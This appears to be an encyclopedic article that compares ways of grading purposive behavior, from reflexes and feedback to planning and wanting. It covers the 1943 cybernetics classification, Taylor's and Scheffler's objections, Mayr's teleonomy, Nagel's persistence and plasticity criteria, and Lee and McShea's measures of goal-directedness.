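# Graded hierarchies of purposive behavior, from reflex to foresight

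## What it means to grade purposive behavior

Purposive behavior is behavior that an observer can describe as aimed at an end, such as a thermostat holding a room at 20 degrees, a rat pressing a lever for food, or a person saving for a house. Calling behavior purposive does not imply a mind. Since 1943 scientists and philosophers have sorted such behavior into grades, or rungs, usually with simple self-correction near the bottom and planning, language or self-criticism at the top. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) offered a classification that covers amoebas, cats and torpedoes. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) divided creatures into four kinds by how they arrive at actions that work. Philosophers still disagree about a question that underlies most of these schemes: whether there is a rung at which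 a system starts to want the ends it reaches, or whether wanting comes by degrees.

### Reflex, feedback, conditioning, planning

A reflex is an inborn response to a fixed class of stimuli, such as jerking a hand back from a hot stove or, in a hungry animal, taking food into the mouth. Animals have few reflexes, but Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, consider them enough to keep most animals alive even without any learning.

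Negative feedback is control in which the gap between the present state and a goal state drives action that shrinks the gap. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 16 switches on the heater, and the gap shrinks as the room warms. At 20 the heater goes off, until the room loses heat through the walls and the cycle starts over. In *An historical essay on cybernetics*, Asaro describes this as a causal circle, in which an action has an effect and the effect brings about the next, corrected action. If the thermostat were wired backwards, so that the heater ran whenever the room was too warm, the heating would widen the gap, which is positive feedback.

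Reflexes and feedback overlap, so they don't form separate first and second grades. The pupil narrows in bright light, which reduces the light entering the eye, and IEEE, the engineers' professional association, lists the pupillary reflex next to the thermostat as an example of a feedback loop. By contrast, a snake's strike at a frog is probably over before any signal from the eyes could alter it, according to Rosenblueth and colleagues.

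Conditioning is learning by association, and it has two forms. In classical conditioning, an animal repeatedly meets a neutral stimulus, such as a bell, together with one that already triggers a reflex, such as food. After several pairings, the bell alone makes a dog salivate. Classical conditioning generally attaches an existing response to a new trigger rather than producing new behavior. In instrumental conditioning, the animal's own act brings the outcome, and the outcome changes how often the animal repeats the act. The review *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* defines it as learning to select actions by the usefulness of their results. In an experiment reported in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026), one lever delivered a sweet drink and another delivered nothing. The mice needed about five days on average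 to reach 50 presses of the working lever in an hour on two consecutive days.

Planning means working out what several possible acts would lead to before doing any of them. A woman who must catch a train at nine remembers the roadworks on the road through town and takes the ring road instead, without having to sit in the jam first. Dennett points out that her brain must contain a good deal of information about the roads, structured so that the options it favors are mostly ones that would work. Otherwise, rejecting options in advance would be no better than choosing at random.

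### Wanting

Philosophers usually use "wanting" to mean a state that combines with belief to produce action and that is satisfied or frustrated by what happens. Suppose Janet wants a mango. She goes to the fridge if she believes there is one in it, and to the shop if she believes only the shop has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes the standard account, on which a creature desires an outcome if it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring that outcome about. A creature can have this disposition without acting on it, as when Janet wants the mango but is too tired to go shopping.

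The definition includes belief because a simpler version, on which wanting something is just being disposed to act so as to bring it about, implies that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. Comparing wants with beliefs also shows what it means for the world to satisfy a want. If Janet believes the fridge holds a mango and it doesn't, her belief is mistaken and she ought to revise it. If she wants a mango and the fridge is empty, her want isn't mistaken, and the contents of the fridge have to change to satisfy it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* describes belief as functioning to match the world and desire as functioning to make the world match the desire.

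The definition has well-known problems. Dennis Stampe, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose nerves then dispose him to serve that way. He fits the definition but doesn't want to double-fault. Some people also wish they had never been born, which no action could bring about. These cases are unusual in human psychology, and a working definition can tolerate them. The word "believes" is a greater problem when comparing animals and machines. A thermostat contains a part that changes with the room's temperature, and whether that comes anywhere near taking something to be true is disputed. So the looser wording, that a want moves a creature toward an outcome together with *what the creature takes to be true*, leaves room for states much simpler than a person's beliefs.

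Wanting is distinct from feeling pleasure. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, notes that the standard account identifies desire by the job it does alongside belief, whatever feeling goes with it. Galen Strawson has argued instead that dispositions to pleasure and displeasure make a state a desire, partly because we can conceive of beings who feel but never act, and they would still seem to want whatever pleases them. The usual reply is that pleasure is commonly an effect of getting what one wants, and so is distinct from the wanting. Strawson's view is also hard to apply in practice, because one would have to know what a system feels before saying that it wants anything, and the tests people apply to rats and robots measure what they do.

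Wanting is also different from having a function. Clocks and guns have functions, but Rosenblueth and colleagues observed that a clock moves toward no particular final condition and that a person can fire a gun at random. A heart has the function of pumping blood but no beliefs about blood. Some philosophers, including Ruth Millikan, do define desire in terms of function, as a state whose function is to produce action. Even on this view, most things with functions don't want anything, because they have no such state.

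Desires vary in strength, so Janet may want a mango more than she wants a nap. We can't infer from this whether a simple system's states could count as desires only to some degree.

### Three things a ladder may rank

Someone who places the cat above the amoeba may be making a claim about flexibility (the cat copes with more kinds of change), about the mechanisms inside each animal that produce its behavior, or about the mental states an observer has good grounds to ascribe to each. In familiar animals the three seem to rise together, so it is easy to give evidence for one and draw a conclusion about another.

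In Dennett's example, a child who studies a weaverbird could build the same hanging nest from the same grass in the same order, and the two would look the same on film. The bird apparently runs a set of special-purpose routines, each with only as much information as its part of the job needs, while the child has an idea of the whole nest. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the conditions and watch how each responds. Lars Wilsson did this with beavers by playing recordings of running water, and they plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow chose to leave inner organization out of their method and study only how an object's output relates to its input, so their method puts bird and child in the same class as long as they respond alike.

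A moth circles a street lamp while, below it, a person talking on the phone walks in circles around the post. From above, the two paths might match.

*Why flying insects gather at artificial light* (Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues, 2024) reports that insects close to a lamp turn their backs to it and rarely steer toward it, although most people would say that a moth is drawn to the light. The evidence comes from film of insects of ten orders around lamps and motion capture of moths and dragonflies. The sky has been the brightest part of the scene for as long as insects have flown, so an insect that keeps its back to the brightest region stays upright. Next to a lamp, the same response tips the insect sideways, and its path bends into a circle because a flying insect accelerates roughly in the direction its back faces. Yellow underwing moths banked at a median of 48 degrees near a lamp, against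 about 14 under a diffuse glowing ceiling. The researchers also simulated an insect with a few steering rules and no rule for approaching the lamp. The median simulated insect moved away from the light at nearly 2 meters per second without the tilting response, but got no farther from it when the response was included.

Fabian and colleagues switched off one lamp and turned on another in an experiment with wild insects. In 37 of 70 recordings, the insect began orbiting the new light, and in 25 of those 37 it also reversed direction. This counts against the old idea that insects mistake lamps for the moon and steer by them, since an insect doing that would keep the light on the same side. A person circling a lamp while absorbed in a phone call might well keep circling it after it was switched off.

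If a moth circling a lamp and a person pacing beneath it during a phone call are graded by how readily they adjust to the lamp, the moth ranks higher. Grading by mental states reverses the order. The person wants to finish the conversation and has beliefs about who is on the line, while the moth's circling gives no reason to think it wants light, since the simulation produced the same circles without such a want. (Moths may want other things, which this case doesn't address, and the three oleander hawkmoths in the study didn't circle at all.) Grading by mechanism is different again, because it can separate two people who walk the same path. A second person who has dropped her keys might search the lit ground in a methodical ring that matches the caller's path. She is following a plan and will stop if someone hands her the keys, while he is pacing without thinking about it.

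### Five questions

Since the existing ladders rank different things, a common set of questions helps in comparing them:

1. Does the system correct errors on the way to a goal?
2. Do the results of its past acts change its later acts?
3. Does it stop seeking an outcome once the outcome loses value, before trying the act again?
4. Does it act now for something it only expects?
5. Can it examine and change what it pursues?

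A thermostat corrects errors, but a striking snake does not once it has launched. To tell whether a system corrects errors, we have to identify the right goal. A circling moth, for example, corrects errors in its tilt, not in its distance from the lamp.

An animal or device learns from results when the outcomes of its earlier acts lastingly change the rule that produces its later ones. Feedback alone does not require such a change. A thermostat's acts affect its later acts, because the heater warms the room and the warmth turns the heater off, but the rule connecting temperature to heater stays fixed, and a room at 16 degrees will trigger the same response next winter as it did this winter. Mice that learn which lever gives a reward have changed their rule in this way. The dog that salivates at the bell has changed too, but the food came whatever the dog did, so its salivation does not count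 as learning from results.

Finding out whether an animal stops working for an outcome that has lost its value takes an experiment, which psychologists call a devaluation test. Manusky and colleagues trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink, then let each mouse drink its fill of the flavor it had worked for. On another day the mouse filled up on the other flavor, so that general fullness could not explain a difference. For ten minutes after each of these meals the lever was available but gave no drink, because a mouse that tasted the drink again could learn afresh that pressing was no longer worth it. Mice with two days on the final training schedule pressed less for the flavor they had just filled up on, while mice with seven days on it pressed about as much as ever. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* sets out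 the usual definition, under which a goal-directed action depends both on knowing what the action causes and on the value of that outcome. The mice with less training met that standard and the others had formed a habit, though the lever and the drink were the same for both groups.

Pezzulo and colleagues point out that animals eat well before their blood sugar gets low. A person facing a long climb may pack food while still full. A system acts on an expectation only if it makes the forecast itself. A heater on a timer also comes on before it is needed, at six for people who get up at seven, but whoever set the timer made the forecast.

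The last question concerns what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Someone woken by a drunk in the street wants to yell out of the window and also wants not to act on that urge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the second desire is often just a means to something else, such as not having rocks thrown at the window. So a person can restrain one desire to satisfy another without changing any basic desire. The thermostat can't do even this much, since its goal changes from 20 to 18 only when someone turns the dial.

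The order of the questions is a hypothesis that evidence could overturn. If the order were strict, any behavior that passed a later question would pass all the earlier ones. The salivating dog is a problem for this, because its mouth waters before food arrives, which looks like acting on an expectation, yet the results of its own acts played no part in the learning. One could reply that the dog as a whole animal passes the earlier questions easily, but that grades animals instead of behavior. Grading animals is awkward because, in the mice, five more days of training moved the same act from passing the devaluation test to failing it.

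Pezzulo and colleagues propose that in animals, planning-like control evolved as further layers on top of simple reflex loops. They present this as a new hypothesis, at odds with the standard view that reflex, habit and goal-directed action use fundamentally different computations. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that each of their own divisions arbitrarily singled out one interesting feature, that their criteria were of mixed kinds, and that many other classifications were possible.

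## The 1943 classification of behavior

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published their classification during the Second World War. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of negative feedback. The highest grades in the classification all involve hitting or catching something that moves. Later authors, including the biologist Michael Levin, have reused the scale.

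Rosenblueth and colleagues defined behavior as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. Because this definition covers nearly everything, they divided behavior into two classes, divided one of those in two, and repeated the process until they reached numbered orders of prediction.

### The divisions

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first divides behavior into active and passive by the source of its energy. In active behavior, the object supplies the energy of its own output, which it may have stored earlier. A thrown stone behaves passively because all its energy came from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive, because it only steers energy that stays in the air around it.

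"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behavior into purposeful and random. Behavior is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A clock is not purposeful because it has no such final condition, and a roulette wheel is designed to have no favored result. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in its own right, regardless of its owners' aims.

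"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defends the word "purpose" on the ground that purpose in voluntary action is a physiological fact. A man who decides to drink chooses to have the glass at his mouth, and his muscles do the rest without his commanding each one. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow suggested that physiologists had made little headway with voluntary movement because electrical stimulation of the motor cortex sets off the output without the purpose. This argument is odd because it starts from what a person is aware of, while their method admits only input and output.

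The classification next divides purposeful behavior by whether signals from the goal alter the movement while it is under way. The torpedo corrects its course as it travels. A frog's strike at a fly, like the snake's strike, is probably too quick to be corrected this way, and a machine aimed at a lamp may hit it without being able to sense light. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that all purposeful behavior needs some signal from the goal at some time, so the frog and the torpedo differ in when the signal arrives. They reserved the word "teleological" for behavior that feedback controls, hoping to keep the study of purpose and drop the old idea of a cause that comes after its effect.

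Lastly, behavior with feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows whatever source it reacts to, and according to the 1943 paper there is no evidence that it predicts where a moving source is heading. A cat chasing a mouse, by contrast, runs toward a point ahead of the mouse.

### When correction makes things worse

Feedback guides an object better than a single aimed strike if the target moves, but it can also go wrong in a way of its own. Suppose a machine is steering toward a light and is 4 cm to the right of where it should be. Call the gap e, and let each correction move the machine back by k times the gap. The new gap is then

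e' = (1 − k)e

| k | Gap after each of three corrections (cm), from e = 4 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 1, 0.5 | The gap shrinks steadily |
| 1.5 | −2, 1, −0.5 | The machine overshoots but settles |
| 2 | −4, 4, −4 | The machine swings back and forth forever |
| 2.5 | −6, 9, −13.5 | The swings grow |

A minus sign means the machine is now to the left of its goal. With k = 2.5, it moves 10 cm to correct a 4 cm error, which leaves it 6 cm out on the other side. It then corrects that error by the same rule and ends up 9 cm out. Each correction is in the right direction but too big. A loop is well damped if something limits these swings. Delay does similar harm in a real machine or arm, because a correction that suited the gap a moment ago may be too large now.

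Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious motor trouble at rest. When he is asked to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings from side to side, and the swings widen as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. They gave no measurements of patients' hand movements, so the evidence in the paper is the resemblance between the two kinds of swing. The comparison was still useful because it turned a clinical sign into a question about the size and timing of corrections.

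### Aiming ahead

To see what prediction buys, put a mouse 6 m from a cat and let it run at 3 m/s, at right angles to the line between them. The cat runs at 5 m/s. If the cat heads straight for the point where they will meet, then after t seconds it has covered 5t meters and the mouse 3t. These are two sides of a right triangle whose third side is the original 6 m, so

(5t)² = 6² + (3t)²

which gives t = 1.5 s.

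A cat that always runs toward the mouse's current position follows a curve and takes longer than one that aims ahead of the mouse. Let r be the distance between them, x the part of that distance along the mouse's direction of travel, and c the ratio x/r. With the cat running at 5 meters per second and the mouse at 3, r shrinks at 5 − 3c meters per second and x grows at 3 − 5c. In the sum 5r + 3x, the terms with c cancel, so the sum falls by 16 every second. It starts at 30, because r is 6 and x is zero, and reaches zero when the cat catches the mouse, so the chase takes 30/16 = 1.875 s.

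The difference is about a third of a second, and it grows as the mouse's speed gets closer to the cat's. Against a mouse running at 4 m/s, the cat that aims ahead needs 2 s and the cat that doesn't needs 3.33 s.

### Orders of prediction

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies a cat's chase of a mouse as first-order prediction, because the cat predicts only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow and arrow is of a higher order still.

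They never gave a rule for counting orders of prediction, and their examples don't quite supply one. In the calculation above, the meeting point depends on the cat's speed as much as on the mouse's, so one could say that the cat, like the thrower, has two paths to foresee. Perhaps the cat's own path doesn't count because the cat can adjust it while running, whereas the thrower can't adjust the stone's. If so, the order is the number of things that have to go right after the last chance to correct them. Prediction would then be most demanding where feedback has stopped, which is hard to reconcile with a scheme that treats prediction as a subclass of feedback behavior. A frog that strikes slightly ahead of a moving fly would be predicting without feedback, and the classification has no place for it.

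The senses and internal organization can both limit prediction. To predict, an animal needs information about time and at least one dimension of space. A bloodhound on a trail gets only spatial information from the scent, so Rosenblueth and colleagues classed trailing as non-predictive, though the same dog might well head off a rabbit it could see. They thought it likely that the nervous system of a rat or a dog does not allow predictions of the third or fourth order. They also suggested that this might explain part of the difference between humans and other mammals, with humans potentially capable of quite high orders. They cited no experiment for this, and one would be hard to design without a rule for counting orders. The suggestion also depends on claims about nervous systems, although they had excluded inner structure from their method at the outset.

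### What the authors conceded

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that each of their divisions was arbitrary and that the criteria differed. They sorted behavior first by where its energy comes from, then by how an observer may interpret it, then by when signals arrive, and then by whether the object extrapolates. They called whatever lacked the chosen feature "an amorphous remainder". They could instead have divided behavior into continuous and discontinuous, or by whether output is proportional to input. A higher class in their table therefore doesn't have more of some single quantity than a lower one.

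Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined purposeful behavior as behavior that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. They acknowledged that this phrase might seem too vague for the distinction between purposeful and random behavior to be of any use, and agreed that the definition was "operationally largely meaningless". They kept the concept of purpose because they found it useful. They valued the classification because it singled out predictive behavior, which might lead to increasingly complex tests of organisms, and because it applied equally to machines and living things.

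### Taylor's objections

The paper grew in importance after Wiener's book *Cybernetics* appeared in 1948. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor examined the paper's definitions one by one. He pointed out that under its definition of behavior, a perfectly still object "behaves" if the things around it move. He also noted that the paper does not define "correlation". In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, which makes it very easy for something to count as a goal.

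Taylor's examples were a stronger objection. A pendulum disturbed by wind returns to its lowest point, and a compass needle swings back toward north. Both reach a definite final condition, yet few people would say either has a purpose. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They remarked that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the paper, but they did not defend every line of it. Von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, quotes them as finding it "desirable" to regard the compass needle's motion as purposeful, with its resting position as the goal. Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, adds that they said much the same of a weighted roulette wheel, and that they thought the adaptability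 typical of goal-directed systems came in degrees. On that view, a compass needle could be slightly adaptable and a torpedo much more so.

The concession conflicts with the 1943 classification, in which only active behavior could be purposeful. In the reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener classed the needle's behavior as passive but were willing to call it purposeful.

They had a better answer about human purposes. A weapon, they argued, might pursue victims its designers never meant it to harm. Its goal would then differ from theirs, and an observer could identify that goal by changing the conditions and watching what the weapon kept adjusting toward. They also asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether the car was driven by a human being or by mechanical sense organs and controls.

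Taylor's complaint about still objects is correct but harmless, since "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" had already said that "behavior" was too broad a term until adjectives restricted it. The pendulum and the compass needle refute the idea that reaching a final condition is enough for purpose, but not the narrower idea of control by negative feedback. As von Glasersfeld explains, a feedback device responds to the relation between a signal and an internal reference value, so the same signal can produce different responses. When a room is at 19 degrees, a thermostat turns the heater on if it is set to 20 and leaves it off if it is set to 18. A compass has no such setting, and the magnetic field alone determines where the needle comes to rest.

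The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whom Tugby discusses in *Teleology*, drew the line differently. A Watt governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed with a pair of spinning weights, which spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the steam supply. The engine's speed and the spread of the weights are linked because the parts are arranged in a particular way. If a mechanic disconnects the governor from the engine, either can vary without the other. In a pendulum, the laws of motion tie the displacement to the force that pulls it back, so the two can't be separated.

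Both repairs work reasonably well, but they require looking inside the object for a reference value or for separable parts, which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had hoped to avoid.

The dispute over the examples rested on a disagreement about the word "purpose". Taylor's conception of purpose relied on belief and desire, though he used "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold. By that standard, the driver of the car has a purpose and the mechanical controls probably don't. The reply shows that the two cars may follow the man in the same way, but it gives no reason to think that the mechanical one wants to hit him.

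### The empty mousehole

Taylor also raised the problem of goal objects that don't exist, which the philosopher Israel Scheffler developed from 1959 on. For example, scientists may search for a nonexistent chemical element. Their search has a goal, but the element can't send them signals, and they can't end up in any spatial relation to it.

Failing to reach a goal is less of a problem. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, counts machines that overshoot for lack of damping among the failure cases, and the machine with k = 2.5 gets further from its goal with every step. An observer can still work out that the goal is zero, because each move points toward zero and is 2.5 times the machine's distance from it.

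Scheffler's example is a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat makes no corrections from which an observer could tell whether it is after a mouse or a bird. It would chase a mouse if one appeared, but Scheffler argued that this does not settle the question, because the cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, and nobody thinks it is crouching there for cream.

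The test can also miss the real goal. Tugby imagines a cat waiting for a mouse. Just as the mouse comes out, the owner offers the cat some salmon, and the cat forgets the mouse. A defender could add that the cat would chase the mouse provided its goal didn't change, but that makes the definition of a goal circular.

Other theorists have proposed that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal. In a thermostat, this would be the position of the dial, which sets the goal at 20 degrees even if the heater is broken and the room never warms up. Critics doubt that anything so simple literally represents a temperature.

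Scheffler's objection still holds against the 1943 definitions, but an experimenter can observe more than the cat's crouch. If the cat stays while the hole smells of mice and leaves once someone has scrubbed the smell away, those inputs and outputs alone are evidence that it is after mice. Such a test wouldn't help with the scientists and their missing element, because their goal depends on what they believe.

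### Control without a view of the mind

Of the five questions in the first section, the 1943 classification covers only error correction and, at first sight, acting on an expectation. It has no division for learning from results, although "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" predicts that a robot modeled on an animal would have only a rudimentary capacity to learn. It also does not distinguish a hungry cat from one that has just eaten and chases anyway, and it has no class for creatures that examine their own goals.

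Even the match between prediction and expectation is loose. On the path that catches the mouse in 1.5 s, the cat uses 3 m/s of its speed to keep level with the mouse, leaving 4 m/s to close the 6 m between them. The mouse therefore stays in the same compass direction from the cat. A cat could run this path by turning whenever the mouse drifts to one side and holding its course when the drifting stops. It would be correcting a present error without forecasting where the mouse will be. An overhead camera would record the same chase from a cat that had worked out the meeting point. It would take other evidence to settle whether a real cat uses an internal model, something inside it that it can use to work out what will happen next. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow would put both cats in the class of first-order prediction, because they ranked behavior by how an object's movements relate to its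 target. They would also put a torpedo that steered the same way in that class, whether or not it wanted anything.

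## End-reaching, programmed and goal-directed processes in biology

Biologists had their own reasons for wanting to talk about purpose without implying a mind. They routinely say that a turtle swims ashore to lay her eggs, or that a wood thrush flies south to escape the winter. Many philosophers and physical scientists wanted to eliminate such sentences, which seemed either to credit the thrush with a plan or to make the coming winter a cause of its autumn flight. Their suspicion had some basis, since early in the twentieth century the embryologist Hans Driesch had explained development by a special organizing power in living things. By the 1950s hardly any working biologist wanted to be associated with his view.

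In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh suggested the word "teleonomic" for end-directed systems, so that recognizing an end would not commit anyone to teleology as "an efficient causal principle" (quoted in Hennig 2011). A biologist could then say that a bird's flight is directed toward an end without claiming that the end causes the flight. Pittendrigh did not define the word strictly, and some biologists later used it for programmed activities while others used it for any useful adaptation.

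### Mayr's program

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr narrowed the term. In *Teleological and teleonomic, a new analysis* (1974), he agreed with biologists who thought that removing teleological language loses something important, and he divided the processes such language describes into kinds. He refined the definitions over the next two decades.

A teleomatic process reaches an end state through physical law alone. A falling stone stops when it hits the ground, and a red-hot iron bar cools until it reaches room temperature. Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, holds that such processes have an end point but no goal, so it makes no sense to ask for what purpose lightning struck a tree. A teleonomic process "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program".

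Mayr defines a program as "coded or prearranged information" that controls a process and leads it toward a goal. The program contains a specification of the goal and instructions for using that specification. It is also material and exists before the process starts, so Mayr's account does not require backward causation. For example, the program that sends a thrush south in October is already inside the bird before it leaves.

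In a closed program, DNA supplies the complete instructions. Mayr thought most insect instincts worked this way. An open program leaves gaps for experience to fill. A gosling hatches with the tendency to follow a parent, but what it meets early in life determines which object it treats as the parent. This doesn't count as learning from results under the second of the five questions, because the gosling doesn't need a reward for following. Mayr also recognized somatic programs, which development builds into the body. When a turkey displays to a hen, his nervous system controls the movements, and his DNA only helped to build it.

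Radioactive decay is teleomatic on this scheme. The philosopher Eve-Marie Engels objected that we can predict a stone's fall, so we could equally say that a program makes it fall. Ernest Nagel had argued similarly about decay. Mayr replied that if a stone falling in the mountains killed someone, Engels would have to say it had a program for killing. This reply is weak, because Engels could say that the program was only for falling and the death was incidental. Mayr's better reply was that laws treat all samples of a substance alike, whereas programs are specific. Every sample of uranium-238 loses half its atoms in about 4.5 billion years, but two species of thrush can winter on different continents even though both obey the same physical laws.

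Mayr's standard examples of teleonomic processes are the development of an embryo, which ends in an adult body, and the migration of a bird, which ends at a particular place. Development also has mechanisms that correct it after a disturbance, but Mayr thought such feedback only makes a teleonomic process more precise. The essential feature for him is that something in the organism initiates the process. The closing of an eyelid against an approaching object therefore counts as teleonomic even if no signal corrects the movement.

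A robot that drives back to its charging dock is teleonomic by Mayr's definition, although he changed his mind about machines. MacNeill (2006), in *Teleological and Teleonomic*, summarizes Mayr's 1974 paper as allowing teleonomic behavior in organisms and man-made machines. By 1992 Mayr considered human artifacts "only analogs". His example was a loaded die, which his definition excludes because it has no stored instructions. The robot's instructions meet the definition because they exist before the trip, specify the dock and control the motors. Mayr also maintained that the origin of a program is irrelevant to its definition. In an essay that appears in Darwin-L's *Message Log 1:153* (1993), he wrote that an individual's genetically based purposive action is "no more nor less purposive" than that of a suitably programmed computer. Elsewhere in the 1992 paper he described each teleonomic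 program as a result of natural selection. That would exclude the robot, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that a program's origin is irrelevant.

### Nagel's objections and his rival test

Nagel criticized this view in a 1977 paper, which Okasha (2022) reviews alongside Mayr's work in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Nagel found the idea of an open program obscure and thought that Mayr's definition sorted cases wrongly. He argued that the knee jerk is programmed, yet nobody would call it goal-directed, and that if Mayr excluded all automatic processes, he would lose some that he wanted to keep, such as the workings of a clock. On the knee jerk, Mayr replied that some reflexes are just side effects of how nerves work, as heart sounds are a side effect of pumping. This is reasonable, but it means that a biologist has to know what a reflex is for before saying whether a program directs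 it toward a goal.

Nagel's main objection to defining goal-directed processes by their programs was that we recognize these processes without seeing a program. People judge that a salmon is heading for its home stream without inspecting its DNA, so he concluded that the judgment must rest on the salmon's behavior. Okasha answers that Nagel confuses how we recognize a goal-directed process with what makes it one. Doctors recognized measles by its rash long before anyone knew of the virus, even though infection with that virus is what makes a disease measles.

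Nagel's criterion for goal-directedness has two main parts. Persistence means returning to the path after a disturbance, as a student on her way to class does after stopping to greet a friend. Plasticity means being able to reach the end from many starting points or by different routes, as the student can when she sets out from the library instead. Nagel's biological example was the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90 percent.

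The bird passes both tests if it resumes its course after a storm and finds its wintering ground from more than one breeding site. The robot passes if it finds the dock from any room and starts again after someone picks it up. An embryo passes within limits, since development can withstand some damage. The falling stone fails if its end is the spot directly beneath it, because a gust of wind can blow it off course, but it passes if its end is simply the ground, which it reaches from any height, with or without wind. Uranium also passes if we call lead its end, because samples of every size decay toward lead.

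### From a sorting to a scale

Both tests invite the question "how much?", and Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, worked out a way to answer it. They measure persistence as the tendency to move toward the goal beyond what chance would produce:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

Here N is the number of moves, G the number that bring the entity closer to the goal, and R the probability that a random move in the same surroundings would do so. On an open line R is 0.5, since half of all random moves bring the entity closer. An entity that always approaches the goal scores 1, and one that moves at random scores about 0.

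For plasticity they plot the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance and fit a line with slope S:

Q = 1/S

If a traveler takes the shortest possible path, S and Q are both 1. If each extra meter of distance adds two meters of path, Q is 0.5.

Lee and McShea tried this on the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in a narrow channel, where an attractive chemical grew more concentrated toward one end. The bacterium swims in straight runs, and between runs it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Its runs last longer when the concentration is rising, so it drifts up the gradient without steering toward the source. Biologists call this chemotaxis. Lee and McShea also asked a person to find a heat source under a metal plate by moving one finger along the lines of a grid, and repeated this 40 times.

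| | Moves toward the goal | R | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, middle of the channel | 13,748 of 26,303 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| Person, 1 to 2 grid units from the heat | 89 of 136 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

The two plasticity values for *E. coli* come from two different goal lines that Lee and McShea drew across the channel. They warn against concluding that a person is more persistent than a bacterium, because the tasks differ too much. They do conclude that goal-directedness varies by degree, even within one individual, since the person's persistence rose once the finger was close enough to feel the heat. They also conclude that it has at least two partly independent components, since the bacteria scored low on one and high on the other.

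The data support the first conclusion, but the bacterial figures are weak evidence for the second. Suppose an entity on a line takes N steps of equal length, G of them toward the goal. It ends up 2G − N steps closer, so the distance gained divided by the path traveled is 2G/N − 1, which is also its persistence when R is 0.5. With equal steps, persistence and plasticity should therefore be about the same. The bacteria scored roughly 0.04 on persistence across most of the channel and at least 0.5 on plasticity. Longer moves up the gradient could account for some of the difference. But Lee and McShea could calculate plasticity only from bacteria that reached the goal line while the camera was tracking them. With equal steps, those bacteria would have made about three quarters or more of their moves toward the goal, compared with 52 percent for the population. The bacteria that arrived probably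 just happened to swim fairly straight. Lee and McShea recognized that short trajectories were more likely to enter the data, though they saw no reason to expect a systematic bias in the slope.

Their thought experiment better supports independence. One person zigzags toward a goal, getting slightly closer with nearly every step but covering a huge distance on the way. Another mostly shuffles about at random and occasionally dashes straight toward the goal.

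### The ball in the bowl

A ball released from rest on the side of a bowl rolls straight toward the bottom, so every move is a good one and its persistence is 1. Its path is as long as its starting distance from the bottom, so its plasticity is also 1. It may overshoot and roll back, but in Lee and McShea's scheme a run ends on first arrival. If pushed aside, the ball returns. By these measures, the ball is as goal-directed as anything can be, while the bacterium, which makes a good move 52 times in 100, hardly differs from something moving at random.

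Using R to remove the effects of walls and outside forces doesn't solve the problem. If we count gravity and the slope as part of the surroundings, any ball released in the bowl will roll down, so R is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. The ball's persistence goes from perfect to undefined, although its movement hasn't changed. Lee and McShea accept that the conditions to correct for depend on what the researcher is interested in. They also say that their measures can't identify a goal-directed system, and they set no cut-off. They designed the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, so researchers have to exclude the ball before they start measuring.

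Nagel excluded the rolling ball by further requiring that the parts that compensate for each other be able to vary independently, a condition that also separates a steam engine's governor from a pendulum. The bacterium meets this condition. If a mutation disabled its receptor for the chemical, the cell would still swim and the gradient would still be there, but the cell would no longer drift up it. The ball has no such part to disable, since the slope beneath it fixes the force that moves it. The distinction is sensible, but an observer can't make it just by watching where things go.

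### Recent uses, and wanting

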